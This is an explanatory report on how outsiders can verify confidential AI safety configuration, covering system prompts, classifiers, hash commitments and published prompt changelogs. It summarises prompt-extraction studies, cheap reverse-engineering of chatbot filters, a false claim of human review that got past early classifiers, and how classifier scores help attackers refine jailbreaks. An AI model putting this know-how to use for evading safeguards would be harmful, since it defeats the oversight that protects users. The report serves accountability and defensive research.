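# Public changelogs, hash commitments and transparency logs for confidential AI safety configuration

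## Safety configuration and what outsiders want to verify about it

Safety configuration consists of the settings that govern a deployed AI model and that the developer can change without retraining it. These are the prompts, filter rules, numerical thresholds, classifier versions, and routing settings that determine which model answers each request. Developers publish some of the configuration and keep other parts secret because an attacker who knows a filter rule can write around it. When a developer later claims that a certain safeguard was in force on a certain day, people outside the company usually have to take its word for it. Possible remedies range from a public changelog, which is a dated list of changes that the developer writes and publishes itself, to cryptographic records and inspection by auditors.

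Suppose a man asks a chatbot on 3 March how much of a sedative he can take after drinking. The chatbot gives him a number, he follows it, and he ends up in hospital. In June, the developer answers his complaint by producing a filter rule that blocks dosage questions about sedatives and alcohol, and claims that the rule was active on 3 March. The man had never seen the rule before. His screenshot of the chatbot's answer doesn't show whether the rule existed that day, because the rule could have existed and missed his question.

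### The layers between a user and a model

The central part of a deployment is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and that determine how the model continues a text. The developer also places a system prompt before the user's message, giving the model plain-language instructions that take priority over what the user writes.

Safety configuration also includes classifiers, smaller AI systems that score text for danger. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has built against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer on its own. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the request, batch by batch, while the model is still writing.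 Each produces a score, and a threshold sets how high the score must be before the system blocks anything. In one experiment, the researchers set the thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A threshold is a single number, and changing it changes what gets blocked for everyone whose traffic passes through that classifier.

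A blocked-term list is cruder, because the software stops the request whenever a listed string appears. Routing rules determine which model answers. On Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, classifiers check every request and any files, search results and stored memory that the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a flagged biology request may go to the weaker Opus 5 and a flagged request about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

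Account-level limits determine which of these settings apply to whom. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* cites "account trust signals" as one input to the company's safeguards and mentions a verification programme that gives some security organisations access to Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same day and be subject to different rules.

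Most of these layers can change within minutes. System prompts, thresholds, blocked-term lists, routing rules and account settings are text or numbers stored separately from the model's weights, and an edit takes effect once the servers load it. Changing the weights takes longer. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the rollout on a Friday, edited the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took around 24 hours. Making new weights takes much longer than restoring old ones because each major update involves new post-training, in which the developer tunes the model on good example answers and then rewards it for better responses, followed by a round of evaluation.

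Classifiers fall somewhere in between, since a developer has to retrain them but can leave the main model alone. After Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in under three weeks, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Updating the biology classifier took "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written rules for what to block), built new training data from it, then retrained and tested the classifier. The update cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%.

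Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but are configured differently. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners, has fewer safeguards. Even an outsider who managed to verify the weights would not know which of the two they were dealing with.

### Five questions

The man with the screenshot needs answers to five questions, and an answer to one of them does not supply the others.

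- Content: what was the text of the rule, including any threshold?
- Date: did that text exist in fixed form by 3 March, and has anyone altered it since?
- Completeness: were there other versions of the rule, or other layers that affected his request?
- Execution: did the rule run on his request?
- Effect: did it work?

The content of a system prompt is fairly easy to verify, since the developer can hand over the file, and outsiders sometimes get it without permission. After the GPT-4o episode, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) set the old and new prompts side by side, using copies that someone else had extracted from the chatbot. A classifier's content is harder to verify. Outsiders can read its constitution, but a network trained on examples based on that constitution blocks the requests, and two classifiers with the same constitution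 could block different ones. A full account of the content therefore has to identify the trained classifier and its threshold as well as the constitution.

A file's timestamp is weak evidence of its date when the company controls the computer. Even a candid account can give an imprecise time. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began to bring up racial politics in South Africa, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt of its bot on X. The statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, put the change at about 3:15 AM PST on 14 May. California was on daylight time by then, so the stated time is ambiguous by an hour, which matters to anyone checking which prompt applied to a particular request. The time is also xAI's own figure.

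Completeness is probably the hardest property to establish with documents, because a set of documents can all be genuine and still leave something out. For example, when Claude Fable 5 launched, most of its restrictions came with a visible notice, but requests for help with cutting-edge AI development got a deliberately weakened answer and no notice. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic disclosed this restriction in one paragraph of a 319-page system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's safety testing) and expected it to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. Goldman also reported that the company decided to make the restriction visible within about a day of release. It is hard to call this concealment, because Anthropic had published the restriction. Still, a user who got a poor answer could not tell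 whether the safeguard was the cause, and a list of all the safeguards that users could see would have been accurate but incomplete.

Outsiders also want to verify execution, because a rule can be in force and never run on a given request. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes only what it flags, about 10%, to a slower and more accurate one. If the sedative rule belonged to the second stage, it could be genuine, correctly dated and live in production, but it might never have run on the man's question because the first stage didn't flag it.

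Some systems do show when a safeguard has intervened. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, the response includes a field that identifies the classifier, so the user can distinguish the block from a refusal by the model itself. This helps users whose requests are blocked, but it would not have helped the man, who got an answer. A more basic problem is that API customers cannot verify which version of a model they are getting, and may be paying for one while a cheaper one answers, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) points out.

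The text of a rule is weak evidence of how it affects a model's behaviour. *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that a system prompt shows what a developer intended, but that its influence on the model varies with phrasing, context length and the other safeguards present. Developers can misjudge the effects of their own prompts. In April 2026 Anthropic told the model behind Claude Code, its programming tool, to "keep final responses to 100 words or less", and set a similar limit on text between steps. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but broader tests after release found a 3% drop in quality.

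Evidence about filters usually comes as a rate. Anthropic reports that its new cybersecurity classifier succeeds over 99% of the time against the technique in the Amazon report. That is strong evidence about attempts overall, but the outcome of a single case can't be determined from it. In the invented case, the developer might be telling the truth that the rule ran, even if the rule failed.

### Who asks, and how a record can mislead them

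The man cares about a single request. Researchers who build on a model care about changes over time, including unannounced ones. Goldman reported that some of the angriest responses to Fable 5's hidden restriction came from people who use such models for their work. A court, like the man, would look at one day, but it can compel the developer to produce documents. That makes the configuration's content easier to verify, but its date and completeness remain about as hard to verify as before.

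Regulators want to know how a safety configuration has changed over time. Neumann and colleagues propose that documentation cover specific versions, change logs, the reasons for each change, deployment settings and the people who approved them. Government testers can sometimes try the safeguards themselves. For example, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.

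A dishonest developer could mislead any of these people in several ways. It could backdate, writing the sedative rule in June and dating it February. It could disclose selectively, handing over the genuine rule but leaving out an exception that staff added on 1 March. It could run parallel versions, with a strict filter for auditors' accounts and a loose one for everybody else. Or it could keep a flawless record of a configuration that its servers never loaded. Neumann and colleagues worry about a similar trick, in which a provider's prompts match what the regulator wants but fine-tuning (further training of the model) makes the model behave differently.

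But honest companies look much the same from outside, because they routinely run different versions in parallel. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own apps and platform on 6 August 2026, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, so for a time the filter depended on where a customer had bought access. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before launch.

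Records can also stop matching the production system without anyone intending to deceive. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI attributed a February 2025 incident, as well as the one in May, to unauthorised changes. If that is right, the prompt in use was for a while not the one the company had approved. A developer can also lose track of how its own system is behaving. Anthropic wrote that each change behind the Claude Code problems had affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the faults. If asked that month why a particular user was getting worse results, the company might well have given a wrong answer in good faith.

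Deceit differs from error in what people at the company knew, which a technical record does not settle. The distinction is more useful for deciding how robust a check must be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, includes a level of assurance at which auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Such an audit can find mistakes but offers little protection against a competent liar. Checks that do not rely on the developer's honesty can expose both mistakes and deceit, though they tend to cost more and require more access.

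### Hash functions and digital signatures

Cryptography offers two basic tools for such checks. A hash function computes a short value of fixed length, called a hash, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specifies the common functions in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), which it has since decided to revise. NIST calls them secure because nobody can feasibly find a file that produces a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. Any change to a file almost certainly changes its hash.

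For example, the widely used function SHA-256 turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop after "dog" changes the result to one that begins ef537f25. If the man had obtained the hash of the developer's rule file on 3 March, he could hash the file that the developer shows him in June and compare the two. If they matched, he would know that the text was the same. Otherwise, he would know that something was different but not what, and it could be the threshold or only a stray space.

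A hash also doesn't show who computed it, so digital signatures are used to identify the signer. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone can check it with the public key, as NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes. In practice, the signer often hashes the file first and signs the hash.

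Suppose a developer sends a customer a signed notice that reads "Sedative filter on since 20 February." If the customer changes 20 to 26, the signature check fails. If the developer later denies sending the notice, the customer can take it to a judge, since nobody without the private key could have signed it. NIST calls this non-repudiation, and it holds only as long as the private key stays secret.

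A signature does not prove a date, however. The developer could write the notice in June, date it February and sign it, and the signature would still pass the check. It could also sign two contradictory notices and send them to different people, who could prove the contradiction only by comparing them. To rule out backdating, someone else must hold a hash of the rule before the dispute starts. This is the purpose of commitments (published values that fix a secret text without revealing it) and transparency logs (append-only public records). Showing that the servers loaded the file requires separate evidence from the machines themselves, such as remote attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software a remote machine loaded.

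## What attackers gain from reading prompts and filter rules

A developer needs commitments only for settings that have to stay secret. If the company in the sedative case had published its filter rule in February, anyone could have saved a copy, and by June there would have been little to dispute except whether the rule ran and worked. So the case for cryptography depends on how much protection secrecy gives, which varies a lot between kinds of settings.

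### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

In the nineteenth century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is practical because designs leak and are slow to replace, while a key is short, random and quick to change. The full workings of SHA-256, for example, are public, and cryptographers don't regard that as a weakness.

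A content filter has no obvious equivalent of a cryptographic key. A system prompt is written in plain English, and an attacker could guess much of it. The closest equivalent is probably a trained classifier's weights. Nobody could work them out from the classifier's written policy, and an attacker who had them could test as many attacks as they liked on a private computer.

But the weights make a poor key. Messages encrypted with a good cipher reveal nothing useful about the key, while every request that a classifier blocks or allows gives a clue to where it draws the line. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, used such clues to build imitations of the filters on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees. Even an imitation that good doesn't by itself get an attacker through the filter,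 and the developer has a chance of noticing the queries used to build it. Changing this key is also slow, as Anthropic took weeks to retrain its classifiers for Fable 5.

### Swire's model of disclosure

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for ciphers, and armies have good reasons to hide things that have no key. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the legal scholar Peter Swire tries to work out when disclosure is right and when secrecy is. He asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders, which gives four cases.

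| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

Publication makes sense in the open-source case and secrecy in the military one. In the information-sharing case, defenders benefit from sharing information with each other, but attackers also benefit if they get hold of it.

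How much attackers gain depends largely on whether they can probe. Hiding a firewall's rules achieves much less than concealing a trench, which may surprise an army once, because a hacker can try the firewall thousands of times with almost no effort and learn from each failure. An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), also considers how attackers pass on what they learn. A review on the Shostack + Friends Blog objects that how much an attacker learns from each attempt is harder to estimate than Swire allows, and that defenders who underestimate it make bad decisions. This is a fair concern for AI filters, because small design choices change how much each attempt reveals. For example, when Fable 5's API names the classifier that blocked a request, it gives attackers the same information that helps honest customers understand what went wrong.

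AI filters don't fit Swire's model neatly. Attackers can probe a chatbot repeatedly with little effort, as they can a firewall, but the defenders' situation looks more like a military one. Swire finds that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them and nobody can order them to install a fix. An AI developer runs its own filters and can repair them centrally, so a private report of a fault may do as much good as a public one. But a private report doesn't make the developer accountable to outsiders, which is what the man in hospital wants.

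### System prompts

Keeping a system prompt secret is difficult. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, planted a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models, with instructions to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher extracted the code from 296 of them. The study counted a model as leaking after one successful attack, so the result does not show that these models would leak reliably. It also does not show that the rest are safe, because 50 had not yet leaked the code when the study ended and the researchers had discarded the other 17. Serpa and colleagues also cite a study of 14,904 custom GPTs (chatbots built on ChatGPT) in which 92.2% were vulnerable to prompt extraction. *Just Ask* (2026), a paper on extracting prompts from frontier models, concludes that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology".

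Attackers who recover a prompt mostly get instructions about tools. In *Configuration, Not Conscience*, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) sorted the text of 407 leaked, reconstructed or published prompts and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and about 5% to safety policy. The sorting was rough, with 35 of 48 sampled passages in the right category, but the gap is large enough that tools would still outweigh safety policy even with many errors.

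The safety text can still be useful to an attacker. After Ásgeir Thor Johnson persuaded Claude to reveal its prompt in May 2025, the writer Drew Breunig compared it with the next version and found a new rule against helping with malicious code, "even if the user claims it is for educational purposes". An attacker who reads that line learns not to try the excuse, though one attempt would have shown the same thing. Breunig also noticed "hotfixes", short instructions that cover a weakness until the next round of training removes it. One told Claude to count letters step by step, which suggests that it had been miscounting them. A hotfix for a safety problem would also point to a weakness in the model, which is probably the best security reason to delay publishing part of a prompt.

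Companies also have commercial reasons to keep prompts secret. Swire (2006), in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competitive advantage as largely independent reasons for withholding information. Prompts seem to be worth copying, since Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding assistant. When a company says it keeps a prompt secret for security, an outsider can't easily tell whether the reason is security or competition.

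Keeping system prompts secret hinders people who want to check a developer's claims more than it hinders attackers, because leaks are more useful to attackers. An attacker can try an approximate copy and see whether it works, but the man with the screenshot needs the exact text for 3 March. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify that the leaked files were accurate, complete or correctly dated. In one series of leaked Claude prompts, the text changed more than ten times as much per version as in Anthropic's official series. They take this as a sign that the leak record is unstable. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps and says it does not intend to prevent techniques that make Claude reveal them.

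### Term lists, thresholds and written policies

Secrecy is more useful for a blocked-term list. Anyone who reads a list of eleven blocked sedatives can see that any other sedative will get through, as will a misspelling of a listed one. Without the list, an attacker has to think of each term before testing it, and each blocked attempt may count against the account. A pharmacist could point out a missing drug, but could review the list in confidence. While the list is in use, it fits Swire's military case.

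A classifier's threshold is of little use to an attacker who can't see the scores. Suppose the sedative classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.7. An attacker who sees only that a request failed can't tell whether it scored 0.71 or 0.99. If he could see the scores, he could rephrase the request and check whether each change lowered its score. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving classifier scores to testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, who used them to refine their attacks. The scores therefore need more protection than the threshold. News that a developer has just loosened a threshold is more useful to attackers than the threshold itself, because they can retry requests that recently failed.

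Developers have explained how they set thresholds. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper that introduced Anthropic's system, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms, such as an increase of 0.5% on multi-turn WildChat conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic has said only that its "safety margin", the band of fairly harmless requests that it blocks out of caution, is larger than for previous models.

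How much an attacker gains from a classifier's written policy depends mostly on its level of detail. Sharma and colleagues published a constitution for chemical weapons that covers topics such as acquisition and production, along with a long list of harmless subjects such as water purification. Anthropic has also published what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should block (ransomware, for instance) and what they should allow (debugging). A criminal learns little from this because he could guess that ransomware is blocked, while security professionals learn which parts of their work the classifiers will block.

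Sharma and colleagues say that they "omit certain details to preserve system security". The government testers received more detail than the public, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers, and Anthropic says that this kept them from "searching blindly for weaknesses". An attacker with the same information would presumably benefit too, but it is hard to say how much, because the testers also had unprotected models and a record of known vulnerabilities.

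Developers are more open about the overall design. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 lists the safety layers in order, from text checks before generation to a check of the finished image. Sharma and colleagues described their architecture to the people they paid to attack it. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of the roughly 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field. This is decent evidence that knowing the layout was not enough to find one, although the prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

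### Misuse-detection rules

Some safeguards detect misuse without blocking it. In 2025 Anthropic described real-time classifiers that stop requests and "more powerful offline classifiers" that look for jailbreak attempts. An offline rule might flag an account that asks forty variants of one question in an hour. The user sees no refusal and so learns nothing about the rule, at least until the developer bans the account. Swire makes an exception for secret surveillance for much this reason. If the developer published the rule, an attacker would ask no more than thirty-nine variants an hour to avoid being flagged.

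A secret rule is harder to defend when it changes the answers innocent people receive, which an offline rule does not do. Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI development work also gave violators nothing to adapt to. According to Goldman, Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". A spokesperson later said that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and Anthropic revised the system card so that these requests go to an Opus model instead. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, counted the covert safeguard among the choices that seemed specific to Anthropic.

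### Offline study and outside review

The best argument for secrecy is that probing a live system leaves traces. An attacker who has the rules can do the trial and error offline, so the first request the developer sees may be the one that works. Imitation filters like those of Yao and colleagues weaken this argument, but publishing the rules would save attackers the effort of building one.

But outsiders keep finding faults that the developer missed. The government testers found that a false claim of human review could get past early classifiers, and one of their jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. In the paid attack on the prototype, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that nobody could have found by reading the constitution. The system had kept sending up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after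 the classifier flagged the output. The Amazon researchers who got round Fable 5's safeguards obtained an exploit in one case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

These examples make a stronger case for outside review than for publication. The government testers worked under private agreements, and the paid attackers needed only a description of the design and a system to attack. But private access depends on the developer's goodwill. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026 that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release.

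### Sorting the settings

A setting can be public if attackers can discover it anyway or can do little with it. Delay suits a setting that loses its value to attackers once the developer replaces it. The delay should run from the replacement, because most of a term list written in February may still be in force in June. Even the date of a change can help an attacker, which is a problem for public logs. On the evidence so far, a reasonable sorting would be:

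- Safe to publish: most of the system prompt, the broad categories in a classifier's policy, the order of the layers, the method for setting thresholds, and the existence of every safeguard, including silent ones.
- Publish late: exact thresholds, ordinary blocked-term lists, and prompt hotfixes for safety weaknesses that the developer has not yet trained away.
- Show only to auditors: classifier weights and scores, the detailed policy with its prohibited requests, misuse-detection rules, and blocked terms that are dangerous in themselves. Some schemes for proving that a guardrail ran require its code to be open source, which would conflict with keeping the weights here if they form part of that code.

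## Anthropic's published system prompts

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. The system prompt is the least risky setting for a developer to publish. Anyone can read the record, and it uses no cryptography, so it is a good first test of what a public changelog can establish by itself.

### What an entry contains

Alex Albert, who led developer relations at Anthropic, announced the release notes on X. He confirmed there that they would not cover the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) described the first version on 26 August in *Anthropic Release Notes*. That version contained one prompt each for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a promise to log future changes. All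 three entries were dated 12 July 2024, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's word about which prompts it had used over the preceding six weeks.

Each entry gives the model's name, a date and the full text of the prompt. Anthropic doesn't list what it changed or explain why. Each model now has its own page, with the newest text at the top. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the Opus 4.7 page, contains three texts in English, dated 16 April, 30 October and 9 November 2026.

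Because the texts are complete, anyone can compare two of them with a diff, a program that shows which lines differ. *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a public archive that Willison built for this purpose in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. He gave the older entries artificial timestamps to match Anthropic's dates, so the archive adds no evidence of when those texts existed. But an automated job now runs every day, and if Anthropic quietly edited an old entry, the earlier wording should survive in a copy that Anthropic doesn't control.

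### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.6 dates from 5 February 2026 and its first prompt for Opus 4.7 from 16 April. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the two. Several additions are safety rules. Anthropic greatly expanded the section on child safety, and told Claude to treat the rest of a conversation with "extreme caution" once it has refused a request for child-safety reasons. A new rule forbids giving specific numbers for diet or exercise when a user shows signs of disordered eating. Another lets Claude decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue, which Willison takes as a defence against people who force a yes or no and then share the screenshot.

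An addition like the one on disordered eating shows that Anthropic wanted this behaviour by 16 April and had not explicitly asked for it in the text it published for February. Someone who got a calorie target from Opus 4.6 in March could cite this change. It wouldn't show that Opus 4.6 lacked such a safeguard, since training or a classifier might have supplied one.

Deletions are harder to interpret. The Opus 4.6 prompt included a sentence naming Donald Trump as the current US president, which Anthropic dropped for Opus 4.7. The reason is fairly clear, because the newer model's knowledge runs to January 2026 and the sentence is no longer needed. Anthropic also dropped a rule against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison reasonably presumed that the new model no longer overused them, but Anthropic's later prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a rule against the same three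 words.

An earlier pair of prompts shows how such guesses can be wrong. Breunig's *comparing system prompts across claude versions* (2025) found that Anthropic had removed all of Claude 3.7's hotfixes from the Claude 4 prompt, and that the new model could count the Rs in "strawberry" without help. Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) tested a different deleted hotfix, which had told Claude to quote every condition of a classic puzzle before solving it. Claude Sonnet 4 still got an altered riddle wrong, and it did so again when Willison restored the instruction. A deletion may therefore mean that training has fixed the problem, or that the instruction had little effect.

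Two prompts for the same model are easier to compare because the developer has presumably not changed the weights. Between April and October, Anthropic added a section to the Opus 4.7 prompt about medicine for children. Claude must now ask for both the child's age and weight if it has neither, and it must not give a dose from memory if it can't find the product's label. This is about the closest real example to the sedative rule. Unlike the man with the screenshot, a parent who got a dose from Opus 4.7 in June could open the page and see that the prompt for that period has no such section.

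A smaller change appears in the Opus 4.7 prompt's description of Anthropic's other products. On 30 October, it listed biology, cybersecurity and "LLM R&D" as the areas in which Fable 5.1 had additional safety measures. By 9 November, the description named Fable 5.2 instead and listed only biology and cybersecurity. The omission could matter because the restriction that Anthropic hid from Fable 5 users at launch applied to research on language models. Anthropic may have lifted the restriction, or someone may have just shortened the sentence. An outsider can cite the diff and its dates when asking Anthropic for an explanation.

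### What the notes leave out

As of late 2026, the index page that links to these texts, Anthropic's *System prompts*, states that for current models Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, get versions that it doesn't publish. Because the published version is used in only some of the chats without search, even a user who had search turned off can't be sure which text applied. The versions probably overlap a good deal. For example, the published section on children's medicine has instructions for when web search is available, which would make little sense if Anthropic had written it only for chats without search.

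Anthropic used to make a broader claim about the notes. Its older *Release Notes* page described them as the "latest default system prompts being used" in the web and mobile apps. Another copy of the *System prompts* index lacks the paragraph about unpublished versions, so Anthropic seems to have added it at some point. The page gives no date for the addition, and Anthropic's log of prompt changes doesn't record changes to what the log covers.

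The release notes have never covered the API. In 2024, the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructed it to respond as if it were completely face blind and never to identify a person from a photograph. Willison wondered whether the model might be better at recognizing faces through the API, where the instruction didn't apply. The notes also don't cover Claude Code or Cowork, Anthropic's app for office work, so they didn't include the limit on response length that lowered Claude Code's quality in April 2026.

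Even in the apps, the core prompt is only part of what the model receives. Willison found in 2025 that the published Claude 4 prompt lacked the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search. A recovered copy of the full prompt had 6,471 tokens of search instructions, including repeated warnings not to reproduce copyrighted text and a limit of one short quotation per response. Someone who read only the published prompt would not have seen these copyright rules. The tool descriptions were still missing in April 2026, but Claude listed 23 tools when Willison asked.

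Rules can also disappear from the published prompt while remaining in use. The prompt for Fable 5 let Claude end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. The prompt for Fable 5.1 doesn't mention this ability, and someone who read only the diff would probably conclude that Anthropic had removed it. When Willison asked Fable 5.1, it described detailed rules for ending conversations and said that they came from a separate block, one of several that Anthropic adds after the core prompt depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence because models make things up, but this one is consistent with the tool descriptions and with what Anthropic says about unpublished versions.

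Anthropic's reminders are probably the most important omission for safety. According to the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic may insert a reminder into a conversation when a classifier fires or some other condition is met. The prompt lists six, including a "cyber_warning" and an "ethics_reminder", but Anthropic doesn't publish their wording. If the sedative rule were delivered as a reminder, the release notes would reveal at most its name.

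### Other developers

Most companies publish less than Anthropic. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines full transparency about system prompts as releasing the exact prompts in deployed systems, keeping version histories and explaining the main design decisions. Anthropic partly meets the first condition and keeps version histories for the texts it publishes, but its notes don't explain its design decisions.

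Seven of the nine companies in the 2026 edition show no transparency about the prompts of their deployed models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. (OpenAI does publish a behaviour specification and release notes.) The other two are Anthropic and xAI. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May 2025 incident but, according to the Future of Life Institute, last updated them in December 2025. The pattern was the same in both 2025 editions. In the summer edition, the institute pointed out that whoever runs an open-weight model, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek, chooses its prompt, so the developer can disclose only the prompt used on its own service. None of the open-weight developers disclosed that prompt.

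OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to include the system prompt in a report to the regulator on each model that falls under its safety chapter. That would let officials see a prompt that the public can't, although a report describes a model at one time and the prompt can change the same day.

The institute's tally also shows why it helps to keep copies. It lists three texts for Claude Haiku 4.5 as of June 2026, but in September Willison mentioned only two on the model's page, an original and one update. The institute or Willison probably miscounted or left something out. But Anthropic rearranged its pages between the two counts, and a reader who sees only the current page can't rule out that an entry was lost in the move.

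### Checking the text from outside

The simplest way for an outsider to check that the published prompt is the real one is to extract the prompt from the live app and compare the two. Willison made a similar comparison in 2025, using a copy from a public collection of leaked prompts. The copy began with the same material that Anthropic had published, followed by the tool descriptions. This is some evidence that the published part is real, but it is not conclusive, because someone faking a leak could start with the official text. Outsiders get better evidence by extracting the prompt themselves, in several chats and with different features turned on.

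Statistical tests can work without any leak. Levin and colleagues (2025) call the problem prompt membership inference, which means working out from a chatbot's answers whether it is using a particular known prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, sets out the steps of their method, Prompt Detective:

1. Choose a set of questions. Ask each one *k* times of the service under test, and *k* times of the same model running under the reference prompt.
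2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a language model such as BERT.
3. Average the embeddings in each group and compute the cosine similarity between the two averages. Call this *s*. It is close to 1 when the groups of answers are alike.
4. Pool the answers to each question, split them at random into two new groups of *k*, and compute the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

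If both groups came from the same prompt, the real split should look like any random one. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a similarity as low as *s*, such a low value would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the prompts probably differ.

Claude suits this test in one respect, because Anthropic doesn't add its core prompt to API requests. A tester can therefore send the published text through the API as the reference and compare the answers with the app's. But the app also adds tool descriptions and feature blocks, so the test might find a difference even if the published prompt is genuine. Finding no difference is also weak evidence that the prompt is genuine. A rule about sedatives changes few answers on other subjects, so a tester who asked about poetry and tax would miss it. A tester also can't run the whole test later. The man could rerun the reference half in June if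 the developer still offered the model, but nobody could then collect the app's answers from 3 March.

Regular monitoring solves the last problem, if someone starts early enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 API endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens, which shift when something behind the endpoint changes. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers. When they asked some of the providers to confirm, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. *You've Changed* (2025) needs only the text of the answers, and compares the distribution of a feature of the writing in two batches. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also works from output alone, and reports costs about a thirtieth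 of those of the next best method of this kind. It looks for inputs where the model is close to switching between two outputs, so that a slight change to the model should change the result.

An outsider could compare such a record with the release notes to find days when the behaviour changed but Anthropic logged nothing. A mismatch wouldn't identify the cause, which could equally be a new prompt, new weights or different server software. These studies also monitored APIs, while the release notes describe apps, which are harder to query automatically every hour. So far the methods look more useful for catching unannounced changes than for confirming that a published prompt is complete.

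### The weak-guarantee objection

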